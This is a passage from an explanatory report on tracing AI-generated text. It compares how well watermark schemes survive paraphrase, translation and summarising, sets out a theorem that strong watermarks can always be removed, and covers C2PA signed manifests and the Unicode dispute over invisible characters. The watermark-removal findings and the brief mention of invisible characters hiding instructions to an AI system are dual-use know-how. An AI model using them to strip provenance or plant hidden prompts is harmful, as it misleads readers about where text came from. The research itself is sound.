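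OpenAI itself warns, in a statement quoted by Rijo, that good results under ideal conditions do "not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use". According to Desmarais, researchers at Cornell University and at the Kempelen Institute in Bratislava had only just gained access to the system and hadn't begun testing. The Bratislava group plans to test it on different languages, subjects and text lengths. OpenAI's synonym test on English answers doesn't show how well the watermark survives across that range.

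### How other watermarks compare

The broadest comparison is an older one, *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It introduced WaterPark, a platform for testing ten watermarks against 12 kinds of change, from lower-casing to translation. The tests used three language models and five collections of text, including legal questions and stories, with the false positive rate set at 1% throughout. For the main results, Qwen2.5-14B wrote the conclusions of academic papers. The table shows detection rates for five of the watermarks.

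| Watermark | Unedited | Synonyms | Typos | Lighter paraphrase | Heavier paraphrase | Into French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green, lists depend on preceding tokens | 99.3% | 88.7% | 22.2% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| Red-green, one fixed list | 99.3% | 97.6% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| Gumbel-max | 99.6% | 98.6% | 95.6% | 64.0% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| RDF | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 73.8% | 97.8% |
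| UB | 98.0% | 92.1% | 3.3% | 51.4% | 10.3% | 25.5% |

The two watermarks that hold up best don't depend on neighbouring tokens. One is the fixed-list version of red-green (h = 0). The other, RDF, takes its random numbers from a long secret sequence, in order of position. Its detector searches for the best alignment between the sequence and the text, so it can still detect the watermark when a few words are missing. The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, because Liang and colleagues chose that pair to differ only in whether the lists depend on preceding tokens. The fixed list did better under most of the changes they tried.

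UB, an early unbiased scheme, is the most fragile of the five. Liang and colleagues attribute this to its ruling out half the vocabulary at each step, which makes a wrong window especially damaging. Gumbel-max and RDF are also unbiased but less fragile. They tie each choice tightly to the key, so each token carries more evidence. In a test resembling a chatbot's answer pasted into a long article, only a tenth of the document was watermarked, in a single block. The detectors for Gumbel-max and RDF still found 86% and 87%, while red-green with changing lists went undetected.

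The same results include the other two schemes, SIR and UPV. SIR derives its token preferences from the meaning of the preceding text, and its detection rate fell from 97.8% to 44% after words were replaced with synonyms and to zero after translation. UPV, which uses a neural network as its detector, found only 40% of the unedited texts.

Many of these numbers are simple fractions, such as 17/18 and 4/18, which suggests that some rest on few texts. The fixed list also did worse when the researchers wrote out contractions in full (83.3%) than when they added typos (93.0%), which is hard to explain except as noise. The paper also describes translation as more damaging to RDF than paraphrase, but its results show the opposite. The large differences between schemes are probably real, but a gap of ten points may not be. The tests may also have altered different numbers of words, so it is safer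 to compare schemes under the same change than to conclude that typos are worse than synonyms.

### Translation

WaterPark tests translation by translating a text into French and back into English. The round trip restores many of the original words, especially names and technical terms, and sometimes whole phrases. On the web, translated text more often stays in the new language, such as a Spanish post based on an English answer. Almost every token is then new. Numbers and names may carry over, but they rarely keep their signal because the tokens before them have changed. A word-level watermark has no obvious way to survive this, whatever its window size.

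Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking ...*, tested four watermarks in four languages, measuring text quality and whether the watermark was still detectable after translation. They point out that most earlier evaluations covered only English. This gap matters because the 92.1% for a fixed green list comes from English text translated into French and back, and may not hold for a language with different word forms or a different script.

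*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used a more distant language and newer systems. (A diffusion language model can fill in the tokens of a text in any order, instead of from left to right.) GPT-5-nano translated the watermarked texts into Chinese and back, and GPT-5-mini paraphrased them. Translation and paraphrasing each made the watermark harder to detect, though using longer texts partly offset this.

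### Paraphrase, and how much text it takes

In the WaterPark results, the detectors for most of the watermarks above still found around half or more of the paraphrased texts. Detection rates were far lower in Meta's results from October 2026. Sander and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a very small model by current standards, paraphrase 200-token answers. Detection fell from 91% to 5% for textGrain and from 92% to 6% for TextSeal2. It fell to at most 7% for all four schemes they tested, including one setting of TextSeal2 with a stronger signal.

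Meta's threshold explains part of the gap, since it allowed only a tenth as many false positives. The paraphraser probably matters more. WaterPark used Dipper, a 2023 model built only for paraphrasing, with settings for how much wording to change. A general chatbot asked to paraphrase can reorder and rebuild every sentence. People who paste an answer into a second chatbot today are doing what Meta tested, so the 5% is the better guide to ordinary use. Sander and colleagues say they expected this result from any watermark that works token by token.

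An older study is more encouraging about text that people rewrite by hand. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues asked people to thoroughly rewrite passages with a red-green watermark. The watermark was still detectable, but it took about 800 tokens on average to detect it at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Even a thorough rewrite keeps some short runs of the original words, and each run adds a little evidence, so the evidence builds up as the text gets longer.

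That threshold is far stricter than OpenAI's. If the score grows with the square root of the length, the same paraphrased text would reach the 1% threshold after about 240 tokens, or 180 words. At Meta's threshold and length, the detector would find about one text in six, so the two studies' results of 800 tokens and 5% are closer than they appear. The red-green watermark may also have been stronger than the ones Meta tested, because designers of a biased scheme can shift the model's choices as strongly as they like.

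Some intermediaries write that much. A blogger who turns a long chatbot answer into a 600-word article produces about 800 tokens, and a forum post often exceeds 240 tokens. Search summaries and feed posts are almost never that long. The median Google summary in Pew's data was about 90 tokens. At the rate implied by the 2023 study, 80 paraphrased tokens would score about 1.3 and 33 tokens about 0.9, both well below the loosest threshold anyone uses.

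The 800 tokens can come from many short posts scored together, about 24 of them at 33 tokens each. But whoever pools the posts would first need to know that they all came from the same chatbot, which is what they are trying to find out. Pooling makes more sense for a single account that has posted paraphrased answers for months. The pooled score could show that the account relies on a particular provider's model, but not which posts came from it.

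It is less clear how much extra length would help with AI paraphrase. If all the paraphrased texts in Meta's test kept the same faint signal, about half would be detectable at roughly 900 tokens. But the 5% could also come from a few answers that the small model hardly changed, in which case the other 95% may have little signal at any length.

### Summaries

When the search tool condenses the forum post to 60 words, it discards most of the content as well as the wording, so any surviving phrases are fewer and shorter than after a paraphrase. None of the percentages above are for an ordinary summary in the same language. *Cross-Lingual Summarization as a Black-Box Watermark Removal Attack* (2025) concludes that current detectors don't reliably withstand translation followed by summary, but that finding doesn't isolate the effect of summarizing.

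A rough calculation shows how little of the signal could survive in a short summary. Suppose the summary copies half of its 80 tokens from the chatbot's answer, in five runs of eight tokens, which would be a lot of copying. With h = 4, the first four tokens of each run have incomplete windows, so only the other 20 copied tokens keep their signal. At a 65% green share, they add three green tokens to the 40 expected by chance, and z is about 0.7. One unmarked text in four would score that high. A one-token window would preserve the signal in 35 tokens instead of 20 and raise z to about 1.2, still far too low. So the lack of a direct test probably matters less than it seems, at least for summaries this short. The result could be different for a summary of several pages that quoted heavily.

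The search tool's model may also add its own watermark to the summary. If both systems belong to one provider and share a key, the detector can't distinguish what is left of the chatbot's watermark from the search tool's. With so little of the chatbot's watermark left, a positive result would almost certainly come from the search tool's watermark.

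## Watermarks tied to meaning, and the limit proved for all watermarks

A paraphrase changes most of a sentence's words but should keep its meaning. Researchers have therefore tried tying the watermark to the meaning, so that a person or another model could reword the sentence without removing the watermark.

### SemStamp

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*, marked whole sentences instead of tokens. Their scheme relies on a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. They trained the encoder on pairs of paraphrases to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings, so an embedding works like a position on a map of meanings. The scheme writes each sentence in four steps:

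1. Before any writing starts, secret random planes cut the map into regions. Three planes make eight regions.
2. The region of the preceding sentence serves as a seed for choosing two of the eight regions. These are the allowed regions for the next sentence, and the other six are blocked.
3. The model writes a candidate sentence, and the encoder finds its region.
4. If the candidate is in a blocked region or too close to a boundary, the software discards it and the model writes another. After a set number of failures, the software accepts the last candidate anyway.

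The detector splits a text into sentences and counts how many are in allowed regions. It then computes z with the red-green formula, using sentence counts instead of token counts and setting γ to a quarter, the share of regions that are allowed.

Suppose the chatbot's 300 words form 15 sentences. Unmarked text would have three or four sentences in allowed regions by chance. If all 15 are in allowed regions, z is 6.7. The person who posts the answer changes about two words per sentence, which should move few of the embeddings far. Even a full paraphrase left 72% of sentences in their original region in one of Hou and colleagues' tests, which used no safety margin at the boundaries. A sentence keeps its mark only if it and the sentence before it both stay in their original regions, so about 52% of the marks would survive. With the sentences that land in allowed regions by chance, the total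 is 9 or 10 out of 15, and z is about 3.4. For 15 sentences, a 1% false positive rate requires at least nine in allowed regions, so the detector would detect the watermark in the paraphrased answer more often than not.

Hou and colleagues compared SemStamp with a red-green watermark on 200-token news texts, paraphrased one sentence at a time. In the harder versions of the test, they picked the paraphrases that shared the fewest pairs of adjacent words with the original. The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

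| Change | Red-green | SemStamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| Pegasus, a small paraphrasing model | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| Pegasus, fewest shared word pairs | 42.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-3.5, fewest shared word pairs | 5.9% | 31.3% |

SemStamp is the more robust of the two, but it still detected only a third of the news texts that GPT-3.5 had paraphrased, and 55% of the book summaries. In the same paper, a red-green watermark with one fixed list, which doesn't use meaning, survived the small paraphrasing models better than SemStamp did. Hou and colleagues object that someone who can query the detector could work out the list.

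SemStamp hardly affects fluency. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, was 10.2 with SemStamp, 10.0 without a watermark and 12.2 with red-green. The main drawback is the extra computation. The model wrote an average of 13.8 candidates for each sentence it kept, and generation was 20.9 times slower. Writing the candidates in parallel would save time but require the same computation. *k-SemStamp* (2024) reduces both the number of discarded candidates and the errors by replacing the random planes with clusters of related sentences, so that a boundary is less likely to separate two paraphrases.

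### What a summary does to marked sentences

The search tool condenses the 15 sentences to 60 words, or about three sentences. If each one merges five of the originals, the encoder gives it a new embedding, and nobody has checked whether that embedding falls in an allowed region. The preceding sentence is also new, so the detector probably uses a different set of allowed regions. Each summary sentence therefore has about a one in four chance of counting as marked, the same as a sentence by someone who never saw the chatbot's answer.

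Keeping one original sentence intact in a summary wouldn't help much, because the sentence before it has probably been removed. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that SemStamp doesn't withstand changes across sentences, such as reordering. They didn't test summaries, but the design suggests that the mark is unlikely to survive them, because it is placed on individual sentences, which a summary replaces.

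Short texts would be hard to detect even if every mark survived. Three unmarked sentences all fall in allowed regions by chance one time in 64, or 1.6%, so even a perfect score on the summary would miss the 1% threshold. SemStamp needs at least four sentences to meet that threshold, and the feed post has only one or two.

### SIR and SynGuard

The semantic invariant robust (SIR) watermark favors certain tokens based on the meaning of the preceding text. An extra model computes an embedding of the text so far, and a trained network converts the embedding into a preference for or against each token in the vocabulary. The software adds these preferences to the language model's own scores. If someone later replaces a word with a synonym, the embedding should barely change, so the preferences for the words that follow should stay nearly the same, unlike in a watermark that depends on the exact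 preceding tokens.

The replaced word itself has no such protection. A similar context produces a similar list of preferences, but the synonym is a different entry on that list and may have a low score. This may partly explain SIR's poor results after synonym replacement and translation in the WaterPark tests described above.

SIR would help a little with summaries that copy phrases. In the earlier calculation, only 20 of the summary's 40 copied tokens kept their signal. If SIR preserved the signal in all 40, at the same strength, z would rise from 0.7 to 1.3, a score that about one unmarked text in 11 would also reach.

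In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) combined SIR with SynthID-Text, the tournament method Google uses in Gemini. Their hybrid, SynGuard, adds both sets of preferences to the model's scores, and its detector takes a weighted average of the two signals, with 70% of the weight on meaning. They tested it with a small language model (1.3 billion parameters) on 200 watermarked texts and 200 texts by humans, each 200 tokens long.

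They report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really have the watermark, with recall, which is another name for the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. Half the texts here have the watermark, so a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. That is a more useful baseline than zero for reading the next table, which gives the detection rate, false positive rate and F1 for each scheme.

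| Change | SynthID-Text | SynGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 0% / 1.00 | 99.5% / 0% / 1.00 |
| Synonyms, up to 70% of words | 82% / 3.5% / 0.88 | 96% / 3% / 0.97 |
| Pasted into human text ten times as long | 99.5% / 53% / 0.79 | 98.5% / 22.5% / 0.89 |
| Light paraphrase | 89.5% / 23% / 0.84 | 90% / 5% / 0.92 |
| Into Chinese and back | 67.5% / 22.5% / 0.71 | 68% / 7% / 0.78 |

Plain SynthID-Text did poorly on the last three changes. Its F1 of 0.71 after translation is only slightly better than flagging everything. SynGuard scored higher throughout, and for paraphrase and translation, nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false positives. Han and colleagues report an average F1 gain of 11.1%. This seems to be a relative figure, since the gains for the four changes in the table average about 10%, or 0.08 in absolute terms. In a separate run of the pasting test, SynthID-Text scored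 0.82 instead of 0.79. Using that score would cut SynGuard's gain on the test from 13% to under 9%.

The synonym result looks too good, because SynthID-Text still detected 82% of the texts after a reported 70% of the tokens were replaced. Replacing that many tokens would leave a watermark with even a one-token window only 9% of its signal. The researchers hid one word at a time and had another language model fill the gap with its most likely choice. They don't describe any step that prevents the model from putting the original word back, so the true amount of change may be much lower than 70%.

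The threshold is a more serious problem, because Han and colleagues chose the one that gave the best F1 for each test after seeing the scores. A provider has to set a threshold without knowing how a text has been changed, and few would accept wrongly flagging 5% of human writing, let alone 22.5%. If only 1% were wrongly flagged, as in most of the tests above, detection rates for the changed texts would probably be lower, though Han and colleagues don't report by how much.

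Translation did much less damage when Han and colleagues used Google Translate instead of a small open model. SynGuard then found 92% of texts after a round trip through Chinese, with 5.8% false positives. Han and colleagues conclude that translator quality matters more than the language. A likely reason is that a good translator returns more of the original wording, which would help a word-level watermark too. But they ran the Google Translate test only on SynGuard, so the result doesn't show how much the meaning-based part contributed. SynGuard took about twice as long to run as SynthID-Text.

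### Marking the summary itself

If the chatbot's mark can't survive the summary, the search tool's provider could still mark the summary as its own. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) found in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* that SemStamp does this poorly. The good summaries of a text all mean nearly the same thing, so SemStamp tends to place them in the same region. If that region is blocked, the software can produce only a bad summary or an unmarked one. *k-SemStamp* makes the problem worse because it is designed to group similar sentences.

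Their own scheme, SeqMark, first has the model write 50 likely summaries and averages their embeddings. It then subtracts that average from each summary's embedding, which leaves only the differences between the summaries, and divides the space of those differences into allowed and blocked regions. Good summaries now fall in both kinds of region, so the software can usually find one that is allowed.

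On one-sentence news summaries, SeqMark had an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.60 for SemStamp and 0.31 for *k*-SemStamp. The quality scores were close to those of unmarked summaries. SeqMark's detector found every marked summary, but its precision was 81%, so it also flagged about 23% of the human summaries if the two groups were the same size. A single sentence either falls in an allowed region or doesn't, so if a quarter of the regions were allowed, about a quarter of human summaries would be flagged by chance. When Le and colleagues pooled 30 summaries at a time, detection was perfect at a 1% false positive rate, but a reader with only one search summary can't do this.

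SeqMark's detector also needs the original prompt and the language model, and it must regenerate the same 50 samples exactly. The search tool's prompt would presumably include both the user's query and the forum post, so hardly anyone outside the company could run the test. A faster version predicts the average embedding from the prompt instead of generating samples, but this lowered F1 from 0.80 to 0.71 on translated sentences.

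SemStamp needs sentences with similar meanings to share a region of the map of meanings, so that its mark can survive a paraphrase. SeqMark needs those sentences to fall in different regions, because otherwise it would have no choice of region when marking a summary. Le and colleagues accept that a strong paraphraser could therefore remove their mark. The paraphrases in their preliminary trials were often poor, but they report only the quality of the paraphrases, not a detection rate.

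### The impossibility theorem

These schemes fail for particular reasons that a better design might avoid. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that no watermark of any design, including those tied to meaning, can be strong if two assumptions hold.

A watermark is *strong* in their sense if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text noticeably worse. The attacker doesn't have the key and needn't know which scheme the provider uses. A *weak* watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as copying, or editing up to some limit.

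The theorem assumes that the rewriter can judge whether a new answer to a question is at least as good as the old one. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing it, and that a model that can write good answers can also grade them. Quality means how well the text answers the question, so the new version doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. If the task was to write an essay, any essay that would get the same grade will do.

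It also assumes that the rewriter can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, even if most attempts fail. Repeated changes must also be able to lead from any good answer to any other, without cycling in a fixed pattern.

We can picture all the good answers to a question as points in a network, with a line joining any two that differ by one small change. A rewriter who makes small random changes and keeps only those that preserve quality wanders at random over this network. After enough steps, their position no longer depends on where they started, just as a well-shuffled pack no longer depends on its original order. The key influenced the starting text but not the steps, because the rewriter doesn't have it, so the final text is almost independent of the key.

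A detector can flag such a text only by accident, at its false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the detector misses the final text about 99% of the time. The simplest form of the theorem guarantees only half that miss rate, because it applies the assumptions only to answers of about median quality or better. A fuller version gets as close to 99% as the assumptions allow. A provider could catch more rewritten texts only by also flagging more texts that never had the watermark. The argument doesn't use any property of the watermark, so it applies equally to watermarks in words, sentences or meanings.

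The assumption about small changes is the easier one to doubt. Some questions have only one good answer, and then no change preserves quality. Zhang and colleagues reply that such an answer can't carry a watermark either, because a watermark needs several good answers to choose from. This is a good reply for sums and recited facts. But where many good answers exist, they might still form separate groups that small changes can't connect. The number of changes in the theorem also depends on how quickly the random walk's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point, which is hard to know for real prose.

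Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three word-level watermarks in 200-token news texts. For the red-green watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 judged the quality only slightly lower. They didn't test a meaning-based watermark, so only the theorem supports the idea for those schemes.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about someone who keeps changing a text until the mark is gone. Most intermediaries aren't trying to erase anything. The person who posted the chatbot's answer changed only one word in ten, perhaps to make it sound more like them. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often marks survive ordinary relaying, which takes measurements like those above. Zhang and colleagues also say that weak watermarks can still make misuse harder and help trace the exact text that a provider marked.

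Ordinary relaying is also more constrained than the theorem's random walk, because someone passing on a claim wants to keep it, while the theorem's rewriter may replace it with anything equally good. A mark in the claims themselves might therefore survive even a retelling. But to place it there, the provider would have to let the key influence what the chatbot asserts, such as which of two true facts it mentions. When only one fact answers the question, the provider must give either a worse answer or an unmarked one, which is the same problem SemStamp has with summaries.

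On the other hand, a text can lose its watermark without any determined effort, as happens when the search tool summarizes the forum post.

The reply that longer texts solve the problem belongs to a separate dispute, which Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*. Sadasivan and colleagues had argued that detection must fail as AI text comes to resemble human text. They measured the difference between the two by total variation (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. The chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. With a TV of 0.1, even the best detector would do this at most 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same reasoning applies to a watermarked text once a paraphrase makes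 it resemble human writing.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that this limit applies to a single sample. Small differences add up over many samples, and the number needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so a TV of 0.1 requires about a hundred. This is a good answer to Sadasivan and colleagues, but it doesn't overcome Zhang and colleagues' theorem about strong watermarks, because text that is independent of the key has no signal to add up. Ordinary paraphrases usually keep a little signal that can add up, but the detector in the example has only one 60-word summary.

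## Signed metadata for text and what copying does to it

A text watermark depends on the model having many words to choose from, so it is weakest in short, predictable text. Signed metadata avoids this problem because the provider attaches a signed record of origin to the finished text without changing the wording, which works as well for 25 words as for 2,500. But the record is separate from the words, so it is usually lost when people pass the text on.

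The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Most examples in its *Implementation Guidance* are photos and videos, but recent versions of the standard also cover text.

### The parts of a manifest

C2PA calls the signed record a *manifest*. If the chatbot in the example used the standard, its software would build one in four steps:

1. It writes a set of *assertions*, which are statements about the text. At least one must record whether the text is new or an edited version of something else. Here it would record that a generative AI model created the text.
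2. It computes a *hash*, a number that depends on every character of the text. With SHA-256, the method C2PA recommends, the hash is 32 bytes long whatever the length of the text, and changing one comma gives a completely different number. C2PA calls this the *hard binding*, because it ties the manifest to one exact text.
3. It combines the assertions, including the hash, into a *claim* and signs the claim with the provider's private key. Anyone can check the signature using the provider's public certificate.
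4. It can add a time-stamp from a trusted outside service, which proves that the signed record existed by that time. If the software was offline when it signed, a later manifest can supply the time-stamp.

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, defines a manifest as the assertions, the claim and the signature bound together in one unit.

A manifest can hold far more information than a watermark. A watermark would need about 500 tokens to identify one conversation among a billion, but a manifest can store the conversation's number in four bytes. C2PA also allows encrypted assertions, so a provider could include a conversation number that only its own staff can read.

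### What a checker can conclude

A checker is a program that recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest and verifies the signature.

If the hash matches and the provider's signature is valid, the text is character for character what the provider signed. A chance match is practically impossible, so this is much stronger evidence than any watermark score. A valid signature doesn't show that the text is true, and one from anyone other than the provider doesn't show who wrote it. The person who posted the chatbot's answer could delete the provider's manifest and sign the text as their own work. The new hash would match too, and the checker would have only that person's claim about where the text came from.

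If the signature is valid but the hash doesn't match, the provider signed a different text. The mismatch doesn't show how much the two texts differ. This one may only be missing a comma, or someone may have attached a genuine manifest to an unrelated text. The provider's name and the time-stamp still suggest where to ask next, but they don't link this text to its origin on their own.

A checker could undo a single changed word by brute force. Trying 50,000 words in each of 300 positions gives 15 million candidates, which an ordinary computer could hash in a few minutes. The forum post has 30 changed words, which gives far more combinations than any computer could try.

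If a text has no manifest, the checker learns nothing about its origin. The text may have lost its manifest or never had one, and a person or any AI system could have written it.

### Three ways to attach a manifest to text

Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard includes a method for plain text, and version 2.4 defines three methods for different kinds of text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers all three. Encypher sells signing services and says it wrote C2PA's text specification.

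For a web page, the manifest or a link to a copy stored elsewhere goes into the part of the HTML that browsers don't display. When the page contains the full manifest, the hash covers the rest of the HTML. A forum would therefore have to sign a thread again whenever a new reply or advert changed the HTML.

Source code, configuration files and other structured text can include either the manifest or its web address in a comment, between fixed lines that mark the beginning and end. An address takes up little space, but the checker can use it only while the server still has the manifest.

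Plain text has no hidden code or comments, so the third method uses invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible *variation selectors*, which choose between forms of the character before them, such as the plain and colourful versions of an emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so the software can turn each byte of the manifest into one selector. It adds the selectors to the end of the text, after a short header.

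*c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for this method, removes the invisible characters before it hashes the text. It also standardizes accented letters, so "é" gives the same hash whether a program stores it as one character or as "e" plus an accent. According to the library's documentation, the C2PA specification reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible.

### The size of an invisible manifest

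The size of a manifest depends on what the signer includes, but the hash, signature and certificates take up about the same space for a sentence as for a book. A 4,000-byte manifest becomes 4,000 invisible characters plus the header. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, 16 of the selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If all byte values are equally common, the manifest adds about 16 kB. The same manifest written into a web page in base64, which stores data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, would add about 5.3 kB.

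The chatbot's 300-word answer has roughly 1,800 characters. Adding the manifest would more than triple that count and make the text almost ten times as large in bytes. The 25-word feed post has about 150 characters. Its own 4,000-byte manifest would add 27 invisible characters for every visible one and make the post about 100 times as large in bytes.

A social network with a 500-character limit would have to leave the manifest's invisible characters out of its count. Otherwise it would reject the post or cut it short, and a checker can't read a truncated manifest. C2PA allows compressed manifests, but a signature is close to random data and hardly compresses. The manifest would have to be under 350 bytes to fit within the limit, and a single certificate is often larger than that.

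Invisible characters also cause trouble for AI systems that read the text. If a model's software splits unfamiliar characters into single bytes, the manifest adds nearly 16,000 tokens to a 400-token answer. The search tool's developers would have a good reason to delete the characters before passing the post to the model.

### The dispute over variation selectors

The plain-text method has led to a dispute with people who work on the Unicode standard. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that the method uses valid characters in a way that breaks the standard's rules. A variation selector is supposed to follow a character that it can modify, but the C2PA method puts thousands of selectors in a row. They made no proposal in the paper, which they wrote in January 2026 as background for the Unicode Technical Committee, the group that decides what goes into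 the standard.

They also quote C2PA's reasons. C2PA chose variation selectors because they are valid characters that don't show on screen. Programs can still handle the result as plain text, and copying the text copies the manifest with it. Constable and Hadley suspect that the EU's AI Act added urgency, because it requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. (The EU code of practice treats free-form text as unable to carry metadata, so that pressure may now be weaker.)

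Constable and Hadley concede that the rules for variation selectors don't explicitly mention conformance. They also accept that C2PA's design is unlikely to disrupt text search or display. An earlier proposal to add two control characters for marking AI text had drawn those objections.

The committee took up the question that same month and discussed fragility, security and conformance at length, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026). It recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and asked a member to clarify which uses of variation selectors don't conform.

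*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, March 2026) proposes defining a valid sequence as one suitable character followed by one selector. Any other selector would be misplaced, and software should display it as a missing glyph, the small box that appears when a font lacks a character. The proposal is a security measure, because invisible characters can hide instructions to an AI system in innocent-looking text. It would also make the 4,000-byte manifest appear as more than 4,000 boxes at the end of the post.

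The committee adopted a revised version in April, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026). It added the formal definitions and promised updated guidance on the abuse of invisible characters. Mark Davis of Google wanted a stronger recommendation to make misplaced selectors visible. Constable agreed that the security problem was important but considered it separate from the metadata dispute and more complicated. The new rules are in the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, a draft of the version planned for release on 15 September 2026.

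C2PA kept the plain-text method in version 2.4. *A Conformant Mechanism for Content Binding in Text Streams* (Condrey, 2026), an individual's informational draft, describes an alternative that separates the metadata from the text with ordinary visible characters. This would satisfy the Unicode rules, but readers would see a block of code under the text, and many would probably delete it before posting.

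The security concern probably matters more to the survival of manifests than the purpose of variation selectors does, though Constable and Hadley are right about that purpose. A forum has little reason to enforce Unicode's rules for their own sake, but a much better reason to remove characters that can hide instructions. A filter that removes those characters will also remove the manifest.

### Copying, editing and quoting

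A manifest in a web page's code is lost when someone copies only the words from the page. Saving the whole page keeps it, but few people share text that way. The plain-text method survives copying better, as this table shows.

| What happens to the signed text | Manifest | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies and pastes all of it | Kept, if every program involved keeps invisible characters | Matches |
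| A platform removes invisible characters | Lost | Can't be checked |
| A platform changes straight quotation marks to curly ones | Kept | Fails |
| Someone changes one word | Kept | Fails |
| Someone quotes a sentence from the middle | Lost | Can't be checked |
| Someone quotes the last sentence | May be kept | Fails |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Can't be checked |
| An AI tool summarizes it | Lost, unless the tool copies it | Fails if the tool copies the manifest |

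These results follow from how the method works, not from tests on real platforms. Encypher says the invisible characters persist through copying and pasting but gives no test results. C2PA says platforms routinely remove or corrupt metadata, but its explanation fits images and video, where platforms change a file's resolution or quality. Text isn't processed that way, so loss rates for images wouldn't be a reliable guide. Text is more likely to lose its metadata through automatic formatting changes or filters that remove invisible characters.

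In the example, the forum post fails the check even if the forum keeps every invisible character, because the poster changed one word in ten. OpenAI's watermark detector still found about two-thirds of texts after a similar amount of editing. The manifest gives better evidence when text is copied exactly, but the watermark is more likely to be detected after someone edits it.

If someone copies two signed answers from a thread into one document, that document will contain two manifests. Encypher's checker reports this as an error, even though both manifests may be genuine.

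A screenshot can have its own manifest if the phone or computer supports C2PA. That manifest would record how the image was made, but not where the words in it came from.

### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA handles lost manifests with a *soft binding*, a way of finding a manifest from the content itself. When a provider signs a text, it can also store the manifest in a searchable repository. A checker who later finds the text without its manifest can search the repository using the identification number in the text's watermark, if it has one, or using a *fingerprint*, a compact description that stays similar when the content changes slightly.

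If the forum post leads to the chatbot's manifest, the hard binding is still broken because the post doesn't match the hash, so someone has to judge whether the post derives from the signed answer. C2PA recommends manual review for fingerprint matches because a fingerprint can match content that is merely similar. In its example, a reader compares a photo on social media with the photo that the search returned. For text, the reviewer would need the original answer, which can't be recovered from the hash in the manifest. The repository would have to store the answer, or the provider would have to supply it.

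The chatbot's answer is probably too short to hold a watermark containing a conversation number, so a watermark that only identifies the provider is more realistic. The checker would know from it whose repository to search, but would then need a fingerprint to find the right manifest.

Someone could also copy a watermark onto different content, which would lead the checker to the wrong manifest. C2PA defends against this by storing a fingerprint in the manifest. The checker compares that fingerprint with the text being checked, and a mismatch shows that the text has changed or never belonged to the manifest.

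Soft bindings can also help when someone replaces a manifest. If the person who posted the answer had signed it as their own work, a search of the repository might find the chatbot's manifest with an earlier time-stamp. This would be good but not conclusive evidence against them, because the time-stamps show only who signed first. If they had written the text themselves and then asked the chatbot to proofread it, the chatbot's signature would also be the earlier one.

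Storing manifests in a repository is voluntary, and C2PA recommends letting creators remove them or decide which ones the public can search. Failing to find a manifest is therefore weak evidence that no AI system was involved.

### Recording sources as ingredients

A summary replaces the words that a hash, watermark or fingerprint depends on. A C2PA manifest can still record where the summary came from by listing the works used to make it. The standard calls these works *ingredients* and distinguishes three kinds. A *parent* is an earlier version of the same work, a *component* is a part of the new work, and an *input* is something a user or program gave to a generative AI model.

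If everyone in the example took part, the records would work like this:

1. The chatbot's provider signs the 400-token answer as new text by an AI model.
2. The person who edits the answer uses software that signs the forum post and lists the answer as its parent.
3. The search tool signs its 60-word summary as new AI text and lists the forum post as an input.
4. The person who shortens the summary signs the feed post and lists the summary as its parent.

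A reader could then trace the 25 words back to the chatbot, even if the feed post and the original answer had no phrase in common. None of the other methods so far can do this. The reader would still have to trust each signer to list their sources honestly, because a signature only shows who made the list.

Ingredients also add to the size problem. Each manifest can include the manifests of its ingredients, so the feed post might carry all four. At 4,000 bytes each, they would add 16,000 invisible characters, or about 63 kB, to 25 words of text. Linking to manifests stored elsewhere would save most of this space.

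The chain breaks at the first person or program that doesn't take part. If someone pastes the answer into a forum without a manifest, the search tool can list the forum post as an input but can't trace the text any further back. Participants may also break the chain for legitimate reasons. C2PA advises against replacing a manifest but accepts that a publisher may want to remove the details of how a work was made and leave only the publisher's own information.

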